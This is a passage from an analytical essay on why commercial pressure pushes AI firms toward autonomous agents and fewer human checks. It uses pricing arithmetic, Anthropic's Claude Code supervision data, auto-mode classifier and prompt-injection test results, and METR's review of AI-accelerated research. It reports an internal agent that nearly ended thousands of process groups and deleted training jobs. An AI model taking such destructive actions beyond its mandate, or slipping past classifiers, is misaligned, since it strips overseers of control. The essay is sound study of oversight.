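A system can also be highly autonomous without having its own goals. A trading program may buy and sell thousands of times a second without anyone's approval, but it does so for a goal its owner chose. Definitions of an agent differ on whether it must have its own goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions, including one from 1997 in which an agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda" and one from 1999 in which it acts to meet its design objectives. Customers have good reason to pay for a system that pursues their objectives unsupervised, but not for one that pursues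 its own. A model might still acquire unwanted goals in training, but that would be a defect in the product.

### The argument that advisers will become agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should think of advanced AI as something like Google Maps. The program scores routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and that AI limited to the calculation would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

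Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that predates ChatGPT, argues that this arrangement won't last. The argument has four premises:

1. People are slow compared with software, so a process that waits for their approval can't run much faster than they do.
2. Buyers want things done, and advice is only a substitute.
3. Acting also makes a system better at learning, because it can choose what to try and observe the result.
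4. People who use agents will therefore outcompete people who use advisers, so competitors will build agents.

Branwen concludes that people will choose agents over advisers unless the agents are considerably worse. Branwen concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or even stop adoption, but argues that the pressure to adopt agents will always be there.

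### When the person is the slowest step

The premise about slow people rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person's review takes a share h of the original time, and software does everything else s times as fast, the whole process runs 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast. This can't exceed 1/h, however large s is. Branwen's example is a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay, so faster software can at most double the system's speed.

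If a report takes 54 minutes to write and 6 minutes to review, dropping the review would save a tenth of the time. Once an AI system can write the report in 5.4 minutes, dropping the review would save more than half. The incentive to remove the reviewer therefore grows as the model gets faster, even though the review still takes 6 minutes.

This arithmetic is correct, but the time saved isn't always worth much. A delay of a few thousandths of a second can ruin a trade, while an hour's legal review hardly matters in a three-week negotiation. People can also supervise several tasks at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, an agent that OpenAI released in April 2025 for programming and later extended to office work. More than 10% of its users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. The waiting times then overlap, and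 the reviewer's attention limits how much gets done. Someone who needs six minutes to review a report can review ten an hour, however many agents are writing them.

Johnston and colleagues also found that people were giving Codex longer tasks. Between the start of 2026 and June, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Approving every step of such a task would use up much of the time saved, so this trend fits Branwen's premise. It doesn't show that users have stopped checking the finished work.

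Branwen adds that a reviewer can eventually do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Players could see when human help had stopped being useful because chess has clear results. But a company that uses AI to screen job applicants may never learn which rejected candidates would have done well, so it can't easily tell whether its reviewers are improving the decisions.

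### Whether buyers want action or advice

Branwen observes that people want to be at their destination, not to get good advice about the route. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues reach a similar view through economics in *The Coasean Singularity*. They argue that nobody enjoys watching an agent compile a price list for gas grills, so people will use one either because it makes a better decision or because it makes an adequate one with much less effort. They also expect agents to take on jobs people wouldn't otherwise attempt, such as contacting dozens of suppliers about a minor repair. An adviser would help much less with that job, because most of the work is contacting the suppliers.

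The advantage of acting over advising depends on how easily customers can explain what they want. Shahidi and colleagues note that someone selling a house mainly cares about price and speed, so an agent could act on a short instruction. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the style and dozens of other things, many of which are hard to rank before seeing the house. An agent buying a house would have to ask so many questions that its job would be much the same as an adviser's. Shahidi and colleagues expect the ease of explaining preferences to be a key predictor of where people adopt agents. Advice alone can also be valuable. They cite evidence that algorithmic help with application essays can considerably raise job seekers' chances of being hired.

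Most useful software has stayed passive, but agents can operate it in place of the person who used to. Spreadsheets and word processors do nothing until someone types, and decades of competition haven't replaced them with versions that act unprompted. This is a fair objection to any claim that software in general tends towards autonomy. But customers are now paying for agents to use these programs, as well as for the programs themselves. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that office workers use the agent mainly to create documents such as reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts.

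Branwen also answers that Google Maps is a "secret agent". Google is doubtless always running A/B tests to increase use of the program, Branwen writes, and drivers who follow its directions change the traffic that it then measures. This is a very loose use of "agent", because each driver still decides whether to follow the route. The example is closer to how A/B tests can shape an assistant's answers, which can happen even if the assistant only advises and has no autonomy.

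Sales since 2025 show strong but still narrow demand for agents. Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 5 million by early June. *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (新浪科技, 2026) reports that Codex and ChatGPT Work, an office-task agent OpenAI launched in July, together had more than 40 million by October. Some of this growth probably came from better placement, because OpenAI made the Codex application the new ChatGPT desktop application in July. The 40 million are about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September, and most people who use its products still mainly ask questions and read the answers.

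Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex and that it had largely replaced the business version of ChatGPT there. Adoption outside the company was lower and more uneven. OpenAI's staff are unusually expert users and are unlikely to worry much about the bill, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary business would buy. The researchers were also OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Heavy use doesn't show that the work was good or that it earned more than it cost.

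Spending on AI outside programming is still modest. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that spending averages less than $75 a month for each person who uses Anthropic's business product for work other than coding. That is well above the price of a basic subscription but tiny compared with a salary. It suggests that most of these users have handed over only a small part of their jobs, although it could also mean that agents do the work very cheaply. Programming has probably led because automated tests can check much of an agent's code at almost no cost.

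### Learning by acting

Branwen's most ambitious claim is that agents will also be more intelligent than advisers. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves in human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no person had reached. A program trained only on human games can also fail badly against moves too poor for any sensible player to make, because it has never seen the right response. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose only to give advice, so in principle it should never be worse than an adviser.

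But a system can act during training without having any autonomy when customers use it. After training against itself, AlphaGo could have worked well as a coach that suggested moves to a human player. Many of the essay's other examples are actions inside the computer, such as choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on or which training example to study next. None of these requires a company to stop asking for a person's approval. The examples support the claim that trial and error makes better models, but they don't show that those models must then act unsupervised.

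A system that acts can give its maker commercially valuable feedback. When an agent writes and runs a program, the agent's maker can often learn whether the program worked, if the customer's contract allows it. The maker of an adviser usually doesn't find out what the user did with the advice. Companies with popular agents may therefore collect better evidence for training their next model. Sales figures can't confirm this, because they don't measure how much a company learned from its customers' tasks.

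The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that little of a model's intelligence comes from acting. His 2023 post *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift.”* compares a language model to a forklift, which has no plans of its own but lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter. In the comments, Barak estimates that 99.9% of the computing behind an agent built on GPT-4 went into teaching the model to predict existing text. A little further training and some instructions turn that predictor into a chatbot or a trading agent. He argues that training on static text is hard to beat because a model can't go through trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward at each one.

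Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or that companies will build them. He thinks tools and agents specialise, with a very large passive predictor supplying most of the intelligence and a small addition directing it towards a goal. The 99.9% figure was a rough estimate for 2023 models, and the share has probably fallen as companies have trained models for longer on tasks with many steps. OpenAI's products still look much as he described. Since July 2026 its desktop application has offered ChatGPT for conversation and Codex for delegated work, so customers can choose an adviser or an agent for each task.

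If Barak is right, Branwen's claim about learning is weaker, but his claim about competition is stronger. A company that has paid to train a general-purpose model can add the agent layer at comparatively little cost. One commenter replied to Barak that people can very easily turn predictors into agents and that there is competitive pressure to do so.

### Whether competition forces the choice

Companies expected agents to sell. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about AI risk, argues that developers build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI writing in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and notes that Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to the "age of AI agents". These are sellers' statements to customers and investors, so they are better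 evidence of strategy than of demand.

The companies have since competed openly for users of agents. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* reports that within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users in July 2026, Anthropic raised the weekly limits on Claude Code, its programming agent, by 50% and extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI was promoting Codex to businesses in competition with Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI systems start to improve their own successors. On that reading, Anthropic's business plan combines Branwen's points about learning and competition.

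This is good evidence that no leading company feels it can leave the market for agents to its rivals. It is weaker evidence that competition forces them to remove human checking. Lower prices and higher limits make an agent cheaper to use, whether or not someone reviews its work. A company could also win customers with an agent that asks for approval at the right moments, particularly in law or medicine, where a mistake can do far more harm than a delay. The number of agents people buy is a separate matter from how they supervise them. Companies compete to offer what customers will pay for, and that depends on how much checking costs those customers.

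### What a check is worth

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to decide claims, and checking each decision takes $20 of staff time. If the insurer checks only one decision in ten, the average cost of checking falls to $2 per claim. Suppose that 2% of unchecked decisions are wrong, that each mistake causes a loss of L dollars, and that a check catches every mistake. Nine claims in ten now go unchecked, so the expected loss per claim is 0.9 × 0.02 × L, or 0.018L. Checking fewer claims saves money when 2 + 0.018L is less than 20, or when L is below $1,000.

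Now suppose the insurer bears only half of each loss, and the people whose claims it wrongly refused bear the rest. Its own expected loss is 0.009L per claim, so it gains from cutting the checks whenever L is below $2,000. When L is between $1,000 and $2,000, the cut benefits the insurer but leaves society as a whole worse off.

| Loss from one mistake | Cost per claim, checking all | Total cost per claim, checking one in ten | Insurer's share of that cost |
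|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $20 | $11 | $6.50 |
| $1,500 | $20 | $29 | $15.50 |
| $2,500 | $20 | $47 | $24.50 |

If the loss is $1,500, dropping the checks saves the insurer $4.50 per claim but costs claimants $13.50, so the total cost rises by $9. The claimants' loss is an external harm unless a court or contract makes someone in the deal pay for it.

The saving also determines how much more an agent is worth than an adviser. If a mistake costs $500 and the insurer bears all of it, cutting the checks saves $9 per claim, so the insurer would pay up to $9 more per claim for a system it could leave mostly unchecked than for one whose every answer it had to review. If a mistake costs $1,500 and the insurer bears half, it would pay up to $4.50 more per claim, although society would be $9 worse off per claim. An AI company that can collect part of this extra payment has a commercial incentive to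 design for fewer checks.

Better models make it reasonable to check fewer decisions. If only 0.5% of unchecked decisions were wrong, cutting checks would benefit both society and an insurer that bore the whole loss, as long as each mistake lost less than $4,000. Worse checking also raises this limit, because each check is worth less. With 2% of decisions wrong, the limit rises from $1,000 to $2,000 if reviewers catch only half the mistakes. If staff lose the skill to judge a system's work, as Branwen expects, their employer may find it profitable to stop asking them to check it, although retraining them might have been the better investment.

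The calculation also assumes that the insurer knows L, which is hard to estimate when large losses are rare. If one mistake in a hundred costs $100,000 and the others cost nothing, the average loss is $1,000. An insurer that decided 100 claims a week and checked one in ten would suffer the large loss only about once a year. After several months without one, its managers could easily conclude that mistakes cost almost nothing.

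### An economy of tools and an economy of agents

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) asks how much output an economy would give up if it used AI only as a tool. The study simulates two extremes from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes researchers more productive but never replaces a worker. In Agent World, AI can fully replace workers and researchers, and the number of agents grows with the stock of computing equipment.

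In Tool World, output is K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65, where K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. In Agent World, L becomes L + ωN, where N is the number of agents and ω is how many human workers each agent is worth. Research raises A in both worlds, but new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges.

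| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Labour in production | people only | people, plus agents worth 1 to 10 workers each |
| Research | tools raise each researcher's output by 10% to 90% | agents work alone, worth 1 to 20 researchers each |
| Mean yearly growth | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median yearly growth | 2.0% | 4.6% |

With no AI, the economy in Sytsma's model grows by 1.8% a year. By 2045, Agent World's output is on average 3.55 times Tool World's, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raise this average. Twenty years of growth at each world's median rate would make Agent World's economy about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's. In about 2% of runs, Tool World finished slightly ahead because agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

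The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support, and then on how much of its income the economy invests in computing. Gains are small until agents dominate research, and growth improves only marginally when they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce. If this is right, a country that adopted agents cautiously would get only a small part of the benefit, but the result comes from the model's assumptions about research, not from observation.

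Sytsma acknowledges that Agent World's advantage is unsurprising, because the model ties growth to the human population in Tool World but not in Agent World. The model also assumes that every agent is safe and at least as productive as a person, that agents are perfect substitutes for people, and that displaced workers cause no economic disruption. Sytsma notes that studies of current AI suggest it complements human labour, which is closer to Tool World. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports other forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, ranging from 0.1% to 30%.

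Sytsma also calculates that, to make up for the lost output, the safety and other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, depending on how much a society dislikes risk. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest, given that the risks people fear from autonomous AI include human extinction. But in the model's median run, if agents could begin to multiply themselves a year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60% of a year's output.

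These gains go to the whole economy, but a company's commercial incentive depends on how much of them it can keep. Strong competition could pass most of the benefit to customers through lower prices, leaving AI companies with thin margins even as the world became much richer. As the insurer's case shows, an agent can also be profitable for both its seller and its buyer while total output falls.

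## How agents are sold and what happens to human checking

An agent that stops to ask for approval takes up its user's time. The pause may also cost the seller money, depending on how the customer pays.

### Three ways to charge for the same work

Anthropic charges by the token for its API, which businesses and developers use to send work to its models. Usage-based charges brought the company about $3.8 billion in 2025, or 83% of its revenue, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026).

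Anthropic includes Claude Code in flat-fee plans such as Pro and Max, up to a usage limit. Payment by result is more common in customer service. The software company Intercom launched an agent called Fin in 2023 at 99 cents for each conversation it resolved, and charged nothing for those it passed to a person.

Suppose each attempt at a job costs the seller $3 in computing. The seller could charge $5 per attempt, $100 a month, or $5 per finished job. Its monthly profit from one customer under each pricing plan would be as follows.

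| What happens in the month | Metered | Flat fee | By result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 jobs, each finished at the first attempt | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 30 jobs, each finished at the first attempt | $60 | $10 | $60 |
| 20 jobs, finished after 25 attempts in all | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| 20 jobs, one attempt each, but the customer's staff must finish four | $40 | $40 | $20 |

Metered pricing rewards sellers for long runs with few pauses, because an agent uses no tokens while it waits for approval. It can also make failure temporarily profitable. In the example, the seller earns $10 more when the customer pays for five extra attempts, though a customer who notices may switch to a more reliable agent.

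With a flat fee, ten extra jobs cut the seller's profit from $40 to $10, so the seller wants short, efficient runs and limits each subscriber's usage. The seller may still gain from autonomy if a more independent agent attracts subscribers, or if people who reach their limit move to a more expensive plan.

Payment by result gives the seller the strongest reason to keep people out of the work. The seller loses its $5 fee on each job that staff have to finish, even though it has already paid for the computing. It can avoid that loss by making the agent more reliable or slower to hand over to a person. The definition of a finished job therefore matters a lot. Intercom's terms have counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, so a customer who gives up can count the same as one who is satisfied.

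The seller pays for wasted computing under every contract except metered pricing, but the damage an agent does is often a larger loss. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company bears that loss under all three types of contract unless the seller has agreed to compensate it, and software sellers commonly cap their liability. Even payment by result therefore leaves most of the damage from a bad action with the customer or with people outside the contract.

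### How people supervise Claude Code

The most detailed public evidence on how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Its researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, from the company's API. The sample covered thousands of customers, but the researchers couldn't link the actions into sessions. For Claude Code, they could follow each session from start to finish. To protect privacy, Claude classified the material and the researchers did not read it.

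Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. Each of these stretches is called a turn. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. They grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. It describes only one turn in a thousand, so it mainly shows what the most ambitious users were doing.

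By default, Claude Code at the time asked permission for each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

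That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for it, because many interruptions steer or end the work without catching anything dangerous. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

Longer turns also leave more time for an interruption. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt set off about five actions for novices and twelve for experts. Expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but if new users resemble the novices and experienced users resemble the experts, new users interrupt about once every 100 actions and experienced users about once every 133. On that rough estimate,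 experienced users interrupt more often per turn but check less of what the agent does.

The comparison may also mix different kinds of people. The approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. The figures are also averages, so they don't show that the people who approve everything are the same people who interrupt.

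The later study better supports the idea that the kind of checking has changed. Between October 2025 and April 2026, users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session, such as what to build and what would count as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Someone can keep control of the plan without approving every command. However, the study left out sessions that run without a person present. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity, and they are likely to have the least human checking.

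People were also less involved in harder tasks. In the API sample, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, so most mistakes could have been undone if someone noticed them.

People clearly approve fewer individual steps than before. Neither study measured how many harmful actions users caught, so it is unclear whether their checking is weaker. Anthropic also sells the product it studied, and outsiders can't examine the transcripts. Anthropic advises regulators not to require human approval for every action, which may be sound advice but would also help it sell agents.

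### The new default

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would run in "auto mode" by default instead of asking the user to approve each step. In auto mode, an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In October Anthropic said it would extend this default to most Claude apps on the same plans. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option called Auto-review.

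Anthropic argues that human approval had mostly become a habit. Users accepted 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The 97% doesn't prove that users were careless, because most requests were probably for safe commands that a careful reviewer would also have accepted.

In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the research company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Still, the gap between testers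 and auto mode is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with people tiring of responding to requests.

The number of actions agents attempt matters, as well as the share of dangerous ones that the check catches. The testers let 910 dangerous commands through and the classifier let through 116. If these rates held in real use, switching to auto mode would let fewer dangerous commands through unless agents attempted almost eight times as many as before. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11%. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

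Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models with no permission checks, so auto mode added very little to the models' own resistance. Separately, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic's changes in response cut the share it missed from 12% to 7%.

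Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The change also makes the product more valuable. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though customers keen to adopt it may have been more productive anyway. At Adobe and Nuro, which use auto mode, engineers now review the finished pull requests instead of checking each step.

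Selling more tokens can't be the only reason for making auto mode the default. Anthropic made the change first on flat-fee plans, where longer runs cost the company money, and simultaneously stopped charging those subscribers for the classifier's tokens. It kept auto mode optional for API and enterprise customers, who mostly pay by usage, though it planned to change their default later. This pattern fits an effort to attract and keep subscribers, and perhaps to avoid bad publicity from accidents, better than an effort to increase their bills.

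### Do companies only supply what users ask for?

A good deal of evidence supports the objection that the pressure for autonomy comes from customers and that companies merely respond to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code's original default, which asked for approval of every file change and command, kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Users had been getting round this default for months before Anthropic changed it. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, and for those sessions auto mode adds a check.

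Demand extends beyond programmers. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research by three outside groups on about 250,000 conversations with Claude. In more than half of them, people delegated consequential tasks. This suggests that people want more than advice, though it doesn't show that they accept the results unread.

But customers' willingness to pay for autonomy is what gives companies a commercial incentive to supply it. A stronger objection is that companies supply only as much autonomy as customers would choose for themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. Users chose between the options that Anthropic had built. For a long time the main choice was between a stream of requests, nearly all of them about harmless commands, and few or no checks. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people check carefully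 when the question is worth their attention. A company that asked fewer and better questions might have found that its customers wanted more oversight than their settings implied.

Defaults also affect people who never make a choice. Anthropic kept any default that a user had already set, but everyone else got auto mode unless they changed it. Enterprise administrators had time to review the change and could turn auto mode off for the whole company, while individual subscribers got a notice. Anthropic could measure how much of the autonomy comes from users' own choices by randomly assigning new customers one default or the other and counting how many switched.

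A buyer may also want less human checking because someone else bears part of the loss when an agent makes a mistake, as with the insurer that checked fewer claims. Companies that sell more autonomous agents to such buyers are responding to real demand, but they are also helping to cause harm to people outside the sale.

### AI companies as their own customers

An AI company that uses its own agents pays only the inference cost, which for Anthropic is a small fraction of the market price. It also gives up the revenue that the same computers could have earned from paying customers. In return, the company gets better models sooner and doesn't have to share that gain with a customer.

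Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. The Next Web reported a share of 80% in June 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Infobae reported in October that the share had passed 90% in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Coding is only one part of research. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based that estimate on ratings from its own models.

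Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* gives some evidence about judgement as well as output. At difficult points in real research sessions, the company compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's. Claude's choice held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

Research output doesn't necessarily grow as fast as the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, considered what this implies for a researcher's total output. One of its estimates uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard way of combining two inputs in economics. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, output is C^0.5 × W^0.5, where C is code and W is all other work. Eight times as much code with the same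 amount of other work then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. Output more than doubled in all of METR's estimates, but they assume that each line of code is as good and as concise as before.

Human checking inside Anthropic has declined too. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions per Claude Code session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Auto mode is now the default for all internal use of Claude Code. Anthropic reports that it once stopped Claude from ending processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and from making deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The incident shows how much access an internal agent can have.

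Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that automating AI research is the core of its business plan, and that the company needs this automation to compete and might fail without it. According to Huxiu, the filing also lists self-improving AI among its safety risks, so investors also read that this work might cause serious harm. Mowshowitz is very worried about automated AI research, however, and companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits over risks they failed to mention.

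### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Anthropic's claims about its own speed used to rest heavily on what its staff reported. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR then got much closer access, and from August to October a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment except free tokens, which it used mainly to analyse data.

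METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less finely tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

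AI probably caused most of this acceleration. METR tentatively estimates its share at about 80%, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. But most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and research also involves choosing questions and interpreting untidy results.

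Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic has a legitimate business reason to keep this evidence secret, but the public would need it to judge how far AI research has been automated.

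The exact speed matters because Anthropic's published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, or the company expects it to be, and AI is the plausible cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

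METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had crossed the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

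If METR's central estimate is right, a month's delay now loses Anthropic about two months of progress at the old rate. Each hour that an internal agent spends waiting for a person would also mean about twice as much lost progress as before, which strengthens the case for removing human checks from the research that produces the next model. METR's public findings don't show whether Anthropic has removed any check for that reason.

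## When more use means more profit

Most people still use AI by talking to it. A company may profit when they talk for longer, depending on how it charges, but usage figures alone don't show whether the extra time benefits the user.

### Four meanings of engagement

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, which companies can measure by time spent or return visits. People often also use the word to mean satisfaction (what users think of the product) or benefit (how much better off it leaves them). Four hypothetical users show how much these three can differ.

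| User | Time spent | Return visits | Satisfaction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a correct answer in one minute and leaves | very low | perhaps none for weeks | high | high |
| Student who comes back every day | moderate | high | probably high | depends on what the student learns |
| Lonely user who stays after saying goodbye | high | possibly high | mixed | doubtful |
| Worker whose agent runs alone for hours | minutes for the worker, hours for the agent | one per task | depends on the result | depends on the result |

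A company that judged its assistant by time spent would count a one-minute answer as a poor session and a slower, chattier answer as an improvement. Its records of a student's visits would look much the same whether the assistant explained the homework or did it. The student may prefer having it done until they take the exam and find they haven't learned the material.

The lonely user had already decided to stop, so the extra time shows that something changed the user's mind, but not that the user benefited from staying. We can learn even less about the worker from the agent's running time. An agent that ran for six hours might have done a hard job well or repeated the same steps without making progress, and the worker may have given it two minutes' attention in either case.

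### What extra use is worth to the seller

A customer's lifetime profit is the monthly margin divided by the share of users who leave each month. Cutting that share from 10% to 5% doubles the average customer's stay from ten months to twenty. The formula holds only if both the margin and the share who leave stay constant, and it excludes the cost of winning the customer.

Suppose inference costs $0.50 per hour of use. A company raises use from 20 to 30 hours a month, and this cuts the share of users who leave each month from 10% to 5%.

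| How the company charges | Monthly margin at 20 hours | Lifetime profit | Monthly margin at 30 hours | Lifetime profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 monthly subscription | $10 | $100 | $5 | $100 |
| Advertising, $0.80 per hour | $6 | $60 | $9 | $180 |
| Metered use, $1 per hour | $10 | $100 | $15 | $300 |

The subscription seller gains nothing, because the cost of the extra computing cancels out the revenue from the longer stay. If it cut departures without adding hours, lifetime profit would rise to $200. Its ideal customer therefore comes back every month but gets help quickly. Cheaper inference weakens the seller's preference for short visits. At $0.25 per hour, the same ten extra hours would raise the subscription's lifetime profit from $150 to $250.

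Advertising triples the lifetime profit, and the user is not billed for the extra hours. Metered use also triples it and earns the most, but it raises the customer's monthly bill from $20 to $30, which gives the customer a reason to ask what the extra $10 bought. This check on extra use is weaker when an employer pays the bill and someone else uses the hours.

The example also assumes that extra hours cause people to stay. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, for an average of 12 months. People who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. But people who like a product will both use it more and keep it, so pushing everyone else to use it more might not make them stay. If departures remained at 10%, the ten extra hours would cut the subscription's lifetime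 profit to $50 but still raise advertising's to $90, so a company funded by advertising would gain from the extra use even if it didn't keep users longer.

### Companion apps and the goodbye

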